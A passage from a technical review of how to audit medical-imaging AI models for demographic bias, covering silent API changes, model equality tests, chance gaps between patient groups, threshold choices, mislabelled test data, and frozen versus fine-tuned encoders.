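The auditor could send the same radiograph twice, once with a note saying the patient is a man and once with a note saying the patient is a woman. Any consistent difference in the output would be a response to the note. To test for a response to the image itself, the auditor would have to change only the patient's apparent sex or race, which nobody can do reliably with a real radiograph. The usual substitute is to send images without demographics and compare error rates between real groups of patients, but those groups may also differ in image quality or how ill they are.

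A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Developers train assistants to respond carefully to protected attributes, and Young and Matthews suspected that an explicit label might trigger caution that a subtler cue would not. They found no sign of this when they used names as the subtler cue, but names are still text, so the result may not carry over to images.

Evidence on images comes mainly from open models. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images and text, on a glaucoma dataset. Its accuracy differed by up to 11.3 percentage points between racial groups. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the gap was between 3.6 and 7.1 points, depending on how the researchers chose the examples, while overall accuracy stayed at about 65%. The exact figures are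 doubtful because two tables in the paper give different gaps for the same selection methods, and the test set had only 1,000 images. Still, an auditor who reports a gap for an assistant should also report the prompt, because a hospital with a different prompt may get a different gap.

Both kinds of test measure a model's outputs, not what it encodes. Llama 3.2, a small open model, gave every identity the same pain rating in each of the six cases that Young and Matthews wrote. When the prompt included the words "Black woman", the model may well have represented them internally even though they didn't affect the rating. Conversely, an answer that changes with a stated race doesn't show that the model could have recognised race from an image.

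Scores reveal slightly more, since a score that varies with age must carry some age-related information, but they may reveal only a little of what the embedding contains. On PAPILA, a small neural network identified people aged 60 or over from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.58 to 0.63 for the glaucoma score among healthy eyes.

### Repeating an audit

An auditor who has saved every prompt may still be unable to repeat the audit, because the company can change the system behind the interface without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints hourly for more than four months by sending a single letter and recording the probabilities of possible first words in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, almost all in open models that companies host for others and none in OpenAI's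 19 endpoints. Two of the companies they contacted replied, but neither would give details.

Most assistants receive a system prompt, hidden instructions that the company adds before the user's question, and these can change too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok in three incidents in 2025. It also cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. Young and Matthews sent their cases without a system prompt, so their results may not hold for a hospital product that adds one to the same model.

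Products may also have filters that block an answer or add to it. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line, but Mount Sinai found that the alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they would hurt themselves. An outsider can't easily tell whether the model or a separate safeguard caused this.

Version pinning solves part of the problem. The auditor requests a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name that the company can redirect to a newer model. If several companies host the same model, the auditor should also use the same company throughout and, where possible, the same numerical precision, as Young and Matthews did. Some services don't offer every setting. Young and Matthews couldn't fix the random seed for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the service they used didn't accept one.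 Even a pinned version may later run on new hardware or behind a new filter.

Pinning relies on the company's word, but an auditor can test statistically whether two interfaces serve the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same set of prompts to both and collect several answers to each. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of one), and compute

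distance = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2S(A, B)

where S(A, B) is the average similarity between an answer from interface A and one from interface B, and the other two terms are the averages within each interface. If both serve the same model, answers should be as similar between interfaces as within them, and the distance should be close to zero. To get a p value, the auditor can shuffle the answers between A and B many times and count how often the distance is at least as large as the real one.

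With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77% of cases in which the researchers had compressed a model or watermarked its output. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's released weights.

Outside auditors don't have reference weights for a closed model, but they can test whether answers from the same interface differ between two dates. They have to save enough answers during the original audit, because it may be impossible to collect them later. A significant difference would mean that the old audit may no longer apply, but it wouldn't show whether the model had become more or less biased. If the difference isn't significant, the test may have missed a small change.

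The newer method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs less data. It looks for prompts where a model's answer can start with either of two words, even at temperature zero, because their scores are almost equal. A tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so the auditor can resend the prompts each day to check whether both words still appear. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in eight of 53 endpoints. One change matched a public notice that the host had replaced the model with an entirely different one. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 50 cents a year.

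Whatever the tests find, an auditor must also trust that the audited model is the deployed one.

Repeating the audit can be cheap too. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for all their queries to commercial services, including $0.66 for GPT-4.1 mini. Audits that need physicians to judge the right answer cost more to set up, but auditors can reuse the cases and judgements when the model changes.

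## When error rates differ between groups, is the model the cause?

An auditor who finds that a model misses more disease in one group has to work out why. The model may be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in that group. But the decision threshold, the mix of patients in the test set, or wrong diagnoses in the test data can also produce a gap, and small gaps often arise by chance.

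### Equal ranking with unequal errors

Suppose a disease head's raw scores, before it converts them to a 0-to-1 scale, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients average 0 and diseased patients 1.5. In group B, every score is 0.3 higher than in group A. In group C, healthy patients average 0 and diseased patients 1.1. All three groups share a threshold of 0.84.

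| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Raising group B's threshold to 1.14 would give it exactly the same error rates as group A. Only a better model or better images would help group C, because no threshold can match its error rates to group A's. Lowering group C's threshold to 0.44 would bring its TPR up to 0.75 but also raise its FPR to 0.33.

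An auditor who gets only yes-or-no answers can't calculate an AUROC. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, though, the error rates give an estimate of how well the model separates the sick from the healthy:

d = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and d is the distance between the average scores of diseased and healthy patients. In groups A and B, d is 1.5, and in group C it is 1.1. For the linear effusion head that Glocker and colleagues trained on Google's encoder, d is 1.26 for Black patients and 1.42 for White patients. A threshold that gave both groups the same FPR would therefore close only about half of the 11-point gap in TPR.

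### How large a gap to expect by chance

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined which kind of gap is more common. They trained 133 simple heads on the frozen features of 13 encoders, using 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Of these, 117 heads detect findings in chest radiographs and the others detect skin cancer or glaucoma. Each head has one threshold for all patients, which catches 80% of the diseased images in the validation data. All 13 encoders are open, so the results are only indirect evidence about closed ones.

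They defined a gap as the highest group value minus the lowest:

Δ = max m − min m

where m is a group's AUROC, TPR or FPR. Because Δ can't be negative, random errors don't cancel out, and the average gap is above zero even for a model that works equally well for everyone. If four groups have the same true FPR and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the average gap will be about 0.04. With two groups it will be about 0.02.

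Lotfinia and colleagues estimated the gap that chance alone would produce in their data. They drew as many patients as the test set contained, at random and with replacement, and included all of a patient's images each time that patient was drawn. They then subtracted each group's value in the full test set from its value in the new sample, which left only the random error. The chance gap was the largest group's error minus the smallest. They did this 1,000 times. The p value is, in effect, the share of samples in which the chance gap was at least as large as the observed gap.

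They resampled patients rather than images because a model tends to give similar scores to radiographs of the same person. To check how much this matters, they shuffled the recorded races among the patients, so that any gap between the groups was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still gave p values below 0.05 for 52% of the gaps in false positive rate. When they resampled patients, the figure was 5%, the rate expected by chance at that threshold.

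### Race gaps within two hospitals

Two of the chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, record race. The table shows the results for the 117 chest X-ray heads within each hospital, corrected for the number of models tested.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Racial groups compared | 4 | 3 |
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant TPR gap | 0 | 0 |
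| Models with a significant FPR gap | 107 | 54 |
| Median FPR gap (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |
| Median AUROC gap (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Median critical value for AUROC | 0.082 | 0.065 |

In the median model, false-positive rates on MIMIC-CXR differed by 12 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Lotfinia and colleagues saw much the same pattern with encoders they had pretrained themselves and with an untrained encoder.

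If the groups differ like A and B in the example, a group with fewer false alarms should also have more missed disease. In MIMIC-CXR, the same racial group had the lowest FPR and the lowest TPR in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two were unrelated. Among patients under 40, for example, the median model raised false alarms on 13 of 100 radiographs and detected 50 of 100 findings for Hispanic patients, compared with 28 and 70 for White patients. The formula above gives a d of about 1.1 for both groups, so the model seems to separate sick from healthy patients equally well in each, but to score Hispanic patients about half a standard deviation lower. The evidence from CheXpert is much weaker, since the same group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest TPR in 48 models, compared with an expected 39.

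Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found the same contrast in a single fine-tuned DenseNet, tested on one radiograph per patient from MIMIC-CXR. How often the model correctly withheld the "no finding" label from patients with disease differed significantly between racial groups, while AUROC did not. Their paper introduces a free toolbox for such tests, which auditors with score-only access can use because it requires only predictions, diagnoses and patient details.

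The toolbox also handles combinations of attributes. It compares each subgroup with the patients who differ from it on every attribute, so women under 25, for example, are compared with men aged 25 or over. A gap between these two groups could be due to sex, age or both, but comparing every pair of subgroups would require so many tests that the correction for multiple testing could hide real gaps.

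The threshold alone explains age gaps less often. Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant AUROC gap between age groups in 64 of the 117 models. The models may be worse for some ages, or those patients' images may be harder to read.

### What a non-significant gap leaves open

It would be easy to read the zeros in the table as evidence that the models rank patients equally well in every racial group. The last row shows why that would be a mistake. The critical value is roughly the smallest gap that the test would call significant before correction:

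critical value = average chance gap + 1.645 × standard deviation of the chance gaps

In MIMIC-CXR, a typical model's AUROC gap between groups would need to exceed 0.082 to be statistically significant. A gap of 0.03, like the one between Black and White patients for effusion with Google's encoder, would usually go undetected, although the threshold is probably lower for a finding as common as effusion.

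Lotfinia and colleagues also measured how often the test detects a real gap. After shuffling race among the patients, they added random noise to the scores of the smallest group. The test detected the resulting gap 25% of the time when the median AUROC gap was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078.

FPR gaps are easier to detect because most radiographs don't show any given finding, so an auditor can estimate the FPR from many images. Estimates of the TPR and AUROC are limited by the few images that do show it. This is probably why no TPR gap was significant in either hospital, even though a score shift large enough to change the FPR by 12 points should usually change the TPR by a similar amount. The contrast between 107 models and none therefore partly reflects how much data there was for each measure.

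The team also applied a simpler version of the test to nine published studies. One of the 34 AUROC gaps between patient groups was significant, compared with 36 of the 49 gaps in TPR or FPR. In one study, dermatologists' AUROC for skin cancer differed by 0.13 between two skin-tone groups. Even that gap wasn't significant, because the smaller group had only 207 images, 48 of them showing cancer.

An auditor can work out before testing whether a dataset is large enough. For a TPR measured on n independent diseased images, the 95% margin of error is about

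1.96 × √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n)

The CheXpert test set that Glocker and colleagues used has 146 images of Black patients with pneumothorax. If a model's true positive rate (TPR) on them is 0.80, the margin of error is 6.5 percentage points either way. For White patients, with 2,826 images and the same TPR, the margin is 1.5 points. A gap of 5 points between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin for Black patients to 2 points would take about 1,540 images, more than ten times as many.

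These margins are still too narrow, because some of the images come from the same patients. When Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients instead of counting images, the chance gap in TPR was a median of 1.44 times as large across the chest X-ray heads they tested. The factor was 2.10 for FPR and 1.18 for AUROC. If the TPR factor applied here, the margin for Black patients would be about 9 points.

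Balancing a test set by resampling can make the margins of error look even narrower, as it probably did in the audit of Google's encoder. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) balanced its test set this way, and the 95% interval for a DenseNet's true positive rate on "no finding" among Black patients shrank from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82 without any new patients.

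### Different hospitals, views and ages

Lotfinia and colleagues got quite different results when they pooled the hospitals. The race gap in AUROC was significant in 40 of the 117 models, and the median FPR gap was 0.21. With one encoder, the pneumothorax head wrongly flagged 34 of 100 radiographs of Asian patients and 11 of 100 of Hispanic patients. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and about three quarters of the Asian patients from Stanford, so this comparison is largely between two hospitals.

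Pooling affected the AUROC gaps less than those counts suggest. The median gap was 0.059 in the pooled data and 0.060 in MIMIC-CXR alone. MIMIC-CXR alone has less data, so its estimates are noisier and a gap of the same size was no longer significant.

The way staff take the radiograph can have a similar effect. Suppose a model has an FPR of 0.30 on bedside images and 0.10 on images of standing patients, whatever the patient's race. If 70% of one group's images and 40% of another's were taken at the bedside, their overall FPRs will be 0.24 and 0.18.

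The view does seem to matter that much in practice. In 112,104 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health, *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* found that front-to-back images, the kind staff usually take at the bedside, had higher odds of showing common abnormalities, even after adjustment for other factors. Patients who need a bedside x-ray are often sicker, so real disease explains some of this difference. In the MIMIC-CXR data that Kim and colleagues used, 60.5% of the frontal radiographs were portable front-to-back images.

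However, the view and age don't explain most of the race gaps in FPR. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients only within the same hospital, the average gap was significant in 114 models. When they also required the same view and age band, it was significant in 88, and some of that drop must come from the smaller groups. By contrast, gaps in AUROC between patients with different kinds of insurance were significant in 59 models within hospitals, but in none once the patients were in the same age band. In most radiographs of patients with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, the patient was aged 60 or over.

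A test set may also leave out some patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used a version of MIMIC-CXR in which race was available only for patients who had been admitted to intensive care. About 100,000 radiographs of people who had only visited the emergency department had no recorded race, so an audit by race reveals little about them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that when such selection distorts the data, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the selection works.

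### Different rates of disease

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models trained on MIMIC-CXR wrongly gave the "no finding" label more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The same groups had fewer false alarms. Random noise would increase both kinds of error, so the team concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these patients. Yang and colleagues later found that the two error rates also moved in opposite directions for CheXzero.

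*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) replied that differences in age and disease prevalence would produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, 9% of Black women over 40 have the "no finding" label, compared with 21% of those under 40.

It may not be obvious why this should matter, because the TPR and FPR are calculated separately for the diseased and the healthy. But a well-calibrated model, one whose scores match real frequencies, should give a higher "no finding" score to a patient who looks young. In log-odds, the difference between 9% and 21% is

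ln(0.21/0.79) − ln(0.09/0.91) ≈ 0.99

If the rest of the image separates the two labels equally well at both ages, with d = 1.5, this raises the younger women's scores by 0.99/1.5 = 0.66 on the scale of the first example. A threshold that gives the older women an FPR of 0.20 would give the younger women an FPR of 0.43. A false positive on "no finding" is a missed disease, so a perfectly calibrated model would miss disease about twice as often in the younger women as in the older women.

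So Bernhardt and colleagues are right that the pattern of errors can't show that a model has learned to underdiagnose. But Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also have a point when they argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ, since a sick 30-year-old is no better off when most people her age are healthy.

In their 2021 study, Glocker and colleagues tested the explanation on a DenseNet, using a test set balanced for race, age and disease. They later balanced the test set the same way in their audit of Google's encoder, with the same DenseNet as the baseline.

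| Black patients (target FPR 0.20) | Original test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| "No finding" FPR, CheXpert | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| "No finding" FPR, MIMIC-CXR | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Effusion TPR, CheXpert (White patients) | 0.71 (0.77) | 0.72 (0.78) |
| Effusion TPR, MIMIC-CXR (White patients) | 0.79 (0.84) | 0.80 (0.85) |

Balancing removed nearly all of the excess in missed disease on the "no finding" label but did not narrow the effusion gap. An auditor who checked only one of these labels could have concluded that balancing helps or that it doesn't, depending on the label.

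They also swapped the training data. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR had the same false positive rate for Black patients in CheXpert (0.23) as the model trained on CheXpert. They suggest that the gap therefore comes from the test set, not the model. This doesn't quite follow, because Black patients are younger and more often have no finding in both datasets, so a model could learn the same association from either.

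### Wrong diagnoses in the test data

Wrong labels are a more serious problem because they can create the appearance of bias or hide real bias. Suppose two groups each contain 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients. Doctors diagnosed everyone in group A correctly but missed the disease in 20 group B patients, so the test set lists those 20 as healthy.

| | A model that is always right | A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes |
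|---|---|---|
| Measured FPR, group A | 0 | 0 |
| Measured FPR, group B | 0.17 | 0 |
| Diseased patients missed, group B | 0 | 20 |

If the test labels miss a fifth of the disease in group B, a model that detects every case will appear to raise false alarms there, while a model that misses the same cases as the labels will get a perfect score. Bernhardt and colleagues make this argument about the 2021 underdiagnosis study, which randomly split the same datasets into training and test data, so both shared any errors in the labels.

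They add that a hospital can correct for differences in age or disease rates by resampling or changing thresholds, but that the best and perhaps only remedy for systematic mislabelling is to relabel the images. An outside auditor could relabel a sample by asking several radiologists to read the images without seeing the original diagnosis, or by using a more reliable test such as a CT scan.

Labels in the large public datasets are another source of error, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. Compared with radiologists' own labels, CheXpert's software had an F1 score of only 0.76 on "no finding". F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect labeller would score 1. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that nobody had checked whether such software works equally well for different groups of patients.

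### Should each group have its own threshold?

If the groups differ like A and B in the first example, separate thresholds would remove the gap without retraining. This is attractive for a closed model because a hospital that receives numerical scores can change the threshold without the developer's help. If the product returns only text, the hospital has no threshold to change. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, although they didn't test whether changing it works.

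Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise several objections to using separate thresholds for each group. The hospital has to know each patient's group, and people don't always describe their race in the same way. Two sexes, four age bands and four racial groups already require 32 thresholds. And if the model ranks patients less accurately in one group, as in group C, separate thresholds generally can't equalise both error rates unless the hospital deliberately makes the model worse for another group.

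Small groups also make it hard to set thresholds accurately. If a hospital used the 146 images of Black patients with pneumothorax to set a threshold with a TPR of 0.80, the true TPR could easily be 6.5 points higher or lower, which may be more than the gap the hospital was trying to close. Setting a threshold for a target FPR would be more reliable, because the same test set has 2,600 images of Black patients without pneumothorax. But the model could still miss disease more often in one group than another, even if their FPRs were equal.

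Separate thresholds also treat patients with the same estimated risk differently. In the calibration example, younger women would need a higher "no finding" score than older women before the model cleared them. That seems defensible if the aim is to miss fewer diseases, but it would send more healthy young women for further tests. When disease rates differ, no imperfect model can have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equally trustworthy positive results in every group.

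Wrong labels make separate thresholds even riskier. If a hospital raised group B's threshold to reduce the perfect model's "false alarms" in the table above, it would start to miss real disease.

Setting thresholds by radiograph view avoids some of these problems because the view is recorded and doesn't depend on how patients describe themselves. Lotter tried this in the 2024 study of acquisition settings. In figures that Lotfinia and colleagues compiled from that study, separate thresholds for each view reduced the race gap in TPR on MIMIC-CXR from 7.7 to 4.2 points for a model trained on that dataset, and from 7.5 to 5.4 points for one trained on CheXpert. The FPR gaps shrank less, from 9.2 to 7.9 points and from 10.9 to 10.5 points, respectively.

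## How do audits of frozen features compare with audits after fine-tuning?

Unlike adjusting a threshold, fine-tuning the encoder changes a model's embeddings and scores, so a gap that an auditor measured on the frozen model may be larger, smaller or absent in the version a hospital deploys. Most of the experiments described so far used frozen encoders. Askari and Golnari list fine-tuned models as still to be tested, as do Lotfinia and colleagues.

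### What stays fixed

In a frozen-feature audit, the model converts images to embeddings in the same way for every customer. The auditor chooses the labelled images, the head and the threshold. This setup matches that of a hospital that buys embeddings and trains its own small classifier on them. The audit is also easy to repeat, because a linear head usually has a single best set of weights for a given set of training images.

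A fine-tuning audit fixes only the architecture and the pretrained weights. The result also depends on which layers the auditor updates, the learning rate, the length of training, the patients in the training data, and the random seed. It describes one adapted model, and the audit matches how a hospital or company uses the encoder when it adapts it to its own task.

Training only a head is the simplest way to adapt a model and needs the fewest resources, according to *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), but it often isn't enough for rare diseases or for outlining tumours in fine detail. Askari and Golnari also note that frozen embeddings can lose the signs of small lesions. If small lesions are more common in one group, an audit of frozen features could find a gap between groups in missed disease that fine-tuning would close.

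### The case for unfreezing

In their audit of Google's encoder, Glocker and colleagues argued that freezing makes a model's biases more likely to carry over to the finished product. Training can't change a frozen encoder's features, so if they separate patients by sex or race, the head trained on them will probably learn separate rules for each group. Unfreezing the encoder lets training change the features and might override the bias. Google's interface allowed only the frozen option, which also ruled out some methods for removing bias.

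They were not very hopeful about the alternative, though. They wrote that fine-tuning is unlikely to "unlearn" biases and may exploit shortcuts in the new training data. (They use the word for training a head on a frozen encoder as well, so it isn't entirely clear which case they meant.)

The first half of the argument is right in one sense, because no head can recover information that the encoder has discarded. But a gap in a frozen-feature audit need not come from the encoder's pretraining. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within hospitals, the median gap in false positive rate was 0.092 for heads on public encoders and 0.093 for heads on an encoder with random weights.

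Freezing an encoder doesn't guarantee that its fairness advantage will stay the same once a head is trained on it. In *AdFair-CLIP*, Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to match chest radiographs to reports while hiding the patient's race. Averaged over five measures, its racial gaps were 54% smaller than an ordinary encoder's when neither had a trained head. With a linear head trained on a tenth of the labels, the gaps were 44% smaller, or 32% smaller when the pretraining data came from a different hospital. The paper calls this step fine-tuning even though the encoder stayed frozen, so an auditor should check what "fine-tuned" means in each study. The percentages are hard to compare because the test set had only 450 images and the ordinary encoder's gaps also changed.

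### Three heads on one encoder

Audits of the same frozen encoder can give different results. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) froze RAD-DINO, an open chest X-ray encoder, and trained three kinds of head to detect eight findings in MIMIC-CXR.

The simplest version was a linear head on the final embedding of 768 numbers. The second put an MLP between the embedding and the linear head, with about 600,000 parameters in all. The third, attention pooling, used features from layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, both for the whole image and for each small patch, and learned which to weight most heavily for each finding. This head was large, with 37.8 million parameters, even though the encoder was frozen.

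After training the heads on the findings, the team froze them and trained probes for race, sex and view on top.

| AUROC | Linear head | MLP | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| Pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| No finding | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.840 |
| Race: Asian | 0.876 | 0.771 | 0.943 |
| Race: Black | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.946 |
| Race: White | 0.890 | 0.831 | 0.945 |
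| Sex | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

Attention pooling performed best on all eight findings and also made race easiest to recover. The MLP made race harder to recover, probably because it was trained only on the findings and discarded some unrelated information. The embedding fed into the MLP was unchanged, so anyone with access to it could still recover race. The same thing could happen inside a fine-tuned encoder, and an auditor who probes only its last layer might conclude that training had removed race when earlier layers still encode it.

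The subgroup gaps did not correspond to the probe scores. Gupta and colleagues compared each group's AUROC with the overall AUROC on a test set they had balanced for demographics. Replacing the linear head with attention pooling narrowed the racial gaps for lung lesions but widened them for pneumonia. Only the gaps between views shrank fairly consistently as the heads became more complex.

They then pooled from different layers. Race scores were 0.86 to 0.88 for layers 2 to 5 and 0.95 for layers 9 to 12, yet the early layers produced some of the largest gaps. A mixture of layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 also produced some of the largest gaps, even though race was easy to read from it, so weaker encoding doesn't reliably go with larger gaps either.

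The study reports only AUROC, with no error rates at a threshold, and doesn't estimate how large the gaps would be by chance. RAD-DINO was also probably pretrained on many of the study's test images, since Lotfinia and colleagues found 40,828 of their own 44,636 MIMIC-CXR test images in its list of pretraining data.

An auditor of a closed model can use only the features that the developer returns. If the endpoint returns just the final embedding, the auditor can use the first two heads but not the third. This matters little if the audit is for a hospital that will use the same endpoint, because the hospital can't reach the earlier layers either. It matters more if the developer builds its own disease detectors on those layers, because an audit of the final embedding would reveal little about those detectors.

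### Does fine-tuning remove a bias?

Fine-tuning appears to preserve much of the difference between groups in a model's embeddings. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on chest radiographs, skin images and online comments, then fine-tuned every layer on different mixtures of subgroups. In the examples they show, the distance between subgroups in the embeddings stayed close to its original value whatever the mixture.

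The mathematics of training suggests why. For the simplest disease head, the loss for one image changes with the embedding z as

∂L/∂z = (s − y)w

where s is the score, y is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one, and w is the head's list of weights. Training pushes the embeddings of diseased patients in the direction of w and those of healthy patients the opposite way. A frozen encoder can't respond to this push, but an unfrozen one can.

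If sex corresponds to a direction at right angles to w, fine-tuning doesn't push the features along that direction, and nothing in the loss penalises the encoder for representing sex. If the diseased patients in the training data are older, w will probably have an age component, and the encoder can lower the loss by representing age more strongly along w. Fine-tuning could then strengthen an age shortcut. This is simplified, because all images share the same parameters, so a change that helps with one image also alters the features of the others.

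An experiment in *Shortcut or Overlap?* fits this account. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of the 24 blocks of RETFound, the open retinal encoder, together with a linear head for glaucoma, and compared the result with a linear head on frozen features. The fine-tuned figures below cover three random seeds. As before, ρ is the rank correlation between score and age in eyes without glaucoma, and D is the drop in AUROC from all eyes to age-matched eyes. The third row is the first row minus the second.

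| | PAPILA, frozen | PAPILA, fine-tuned | ODIR-5K, frozen | ODIR-5K, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all eyes | 0.826 | 0.827 to 0.837 | 0.827 | 0.910 to 0.912 |
| D | 0.042 | 0.097 to 0.111 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| AUROC, age-matched eyes | 0.784 | 0.716 to 0.738 | 0.815 | 0.899 to 0.901 |
| ρ | 0.259 | 0.465 to 0.499 | 0.107 | 0.145 to 0.152 |

On PAPILA, overall AUROC was about the same before and after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model's scores followed age much more closely, and it was worse at telling glaucomatous from healthy eyes of the same age. The 95% intervals for the increases in ρ and D excluded zero with every seed, though only narrowly for D.

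On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning raised AUROC by more than 0.08, and the full improvement remained in age-matched eyes. D didn't change detectably, and ρ rose slightly.

Part of the PAPILA result may come from the choice of layer. The frozen figures use features from two-thirds of the way through the network, while the fine-tuned models use the final layer. A linear head on frozen final-layer features had an AUROC of 0.860 on PAPILA, better than any fine-tuned model. So fine-tuning may have lowered AUROC, and some of the rise in ρ might have appeared without it. The paper doesn't give ρ for the frozen final layer, which would help settle this.

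It's also unclear why the results differ between the datasets. PAPILA has only 420 eyes and a strong link between age and diagnosis, while ODIR-5K has 6,713 eyes and a weak link. Sharma acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of size and confounding. An auditor could try to separate them by fine-tuning on a random 420 eyes from ODIR-5K, and then on a set of the same size with younger controls.

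Balanced training data doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will make a model fairer. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) put together about 1,200 NIH radiographs, with nearly equal numbers of younger and older men and women for each of six diseases. After full fine-tuning, the average difference between men's and women's error rates fell from 2.9% to 1.4% for GLoRIA, a model pretrained on CheXpert, but rose from 2.3% to 6.8% for MedCLIP. Overall, GLoRIA became fairer and the other models became less fair.

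These changes could easily be noise. The test set had about 240 images, or roughly 20 men and 20 women with each disease. With so few patients, chance alone should produce a difference of about 8 points on this measure as the paper defines it. All the figures above are smaller, so the team may have calculated them differently.

Before fine-tuning, the models had no trained head and classified radiographs by comparing them with text descriptions, without any labelled examples. Comparing results before and after fine-tuning therefore mixes the effect of learning the task with that of unfreezing the encoder. Sun and colleagues also tried LoRA, which changes far fewer parameters, but published fairness measures only for full fine-tuning.

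### The patients used for fine-tuning

The performance gaps between demographic groups in a fine-tuned model can depend heavily on how much data was used to fine-tune it. In an early experiment in *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?*, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RETFound to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in Brazilian patients. They reduced the training data in steps and measured the AUROC gap between the best and worst of four age bands.

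| Share of training data | Images, approximately | AUROC | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 850 | 0.917 | 0.075 | 0.041 |
| 75% | 640 | 0.865 | 0.164 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 425 | 0.813 | 0.139 | 0.002 |
| 25% | 210 | 0.689 | 0.240 | <0.001 |
| 10% | 85 | 0.536 | 0.088 | 0.024 |

RETFound's age gap was about three times as wide with a quarter of the data as with all of it. With a tenth, the gap was small again, but only because the model was barely better than chance for anyone. The individual gaps are noisy because the youngest and oldest bands have few patients. Queiroz and colleagues also compared RETFound with a network trained from scratch, which had a lower AUROC (0.653) and a wider age gap (0.223) on the full data. They didn't test a frozen RETFound, so the experiment doesn't show whether freezing is fairer with only 200 labelled images, which is what a hospital with that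 many would most want to know.

In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) varied the patients' ages as well as the amount of data. They fully fine-tuned EVA-X, an open chest X-ray encoder, to detect an enlarged heart in PadChest, using 5,000 images without the condition and 100 to 500 with it. The table gives average precision on the same test patients. This measure is 1 if the model ranks every diseased image above every healthy one, and it drops quickly when healthy images rank near the top. The figures for older patients are calculated from the differences the team reports.

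| Patients used for fine-tuning | 100 diseased images | 500 diseased images |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 only | 0.596 | 0.670 |
| 60 and over only | 0.643 | 0.655 |
| Both | 0.538 | 0.654 |

With EVA-X, training on older patients worked better when diseased images were scarce, and training on younger patients worked slightly better when there were more. The advantage of younger over older patients rose by 0.062 between the two conditions. On the same task, it fell by 0.077 with DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder. On retinal photographs, it fell by about 0.067 with both a specialist and a generalist encoder.

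The statistical tests account for uncertainty about the test patients but not for variation between training runs. Oddly, mixed data did worse than either age group alone at 100 images, and this result might not hold in a second run. The study also focuses on overall precision, so it is more useful for deciding which data to collect than for identifying which patients the model fails.

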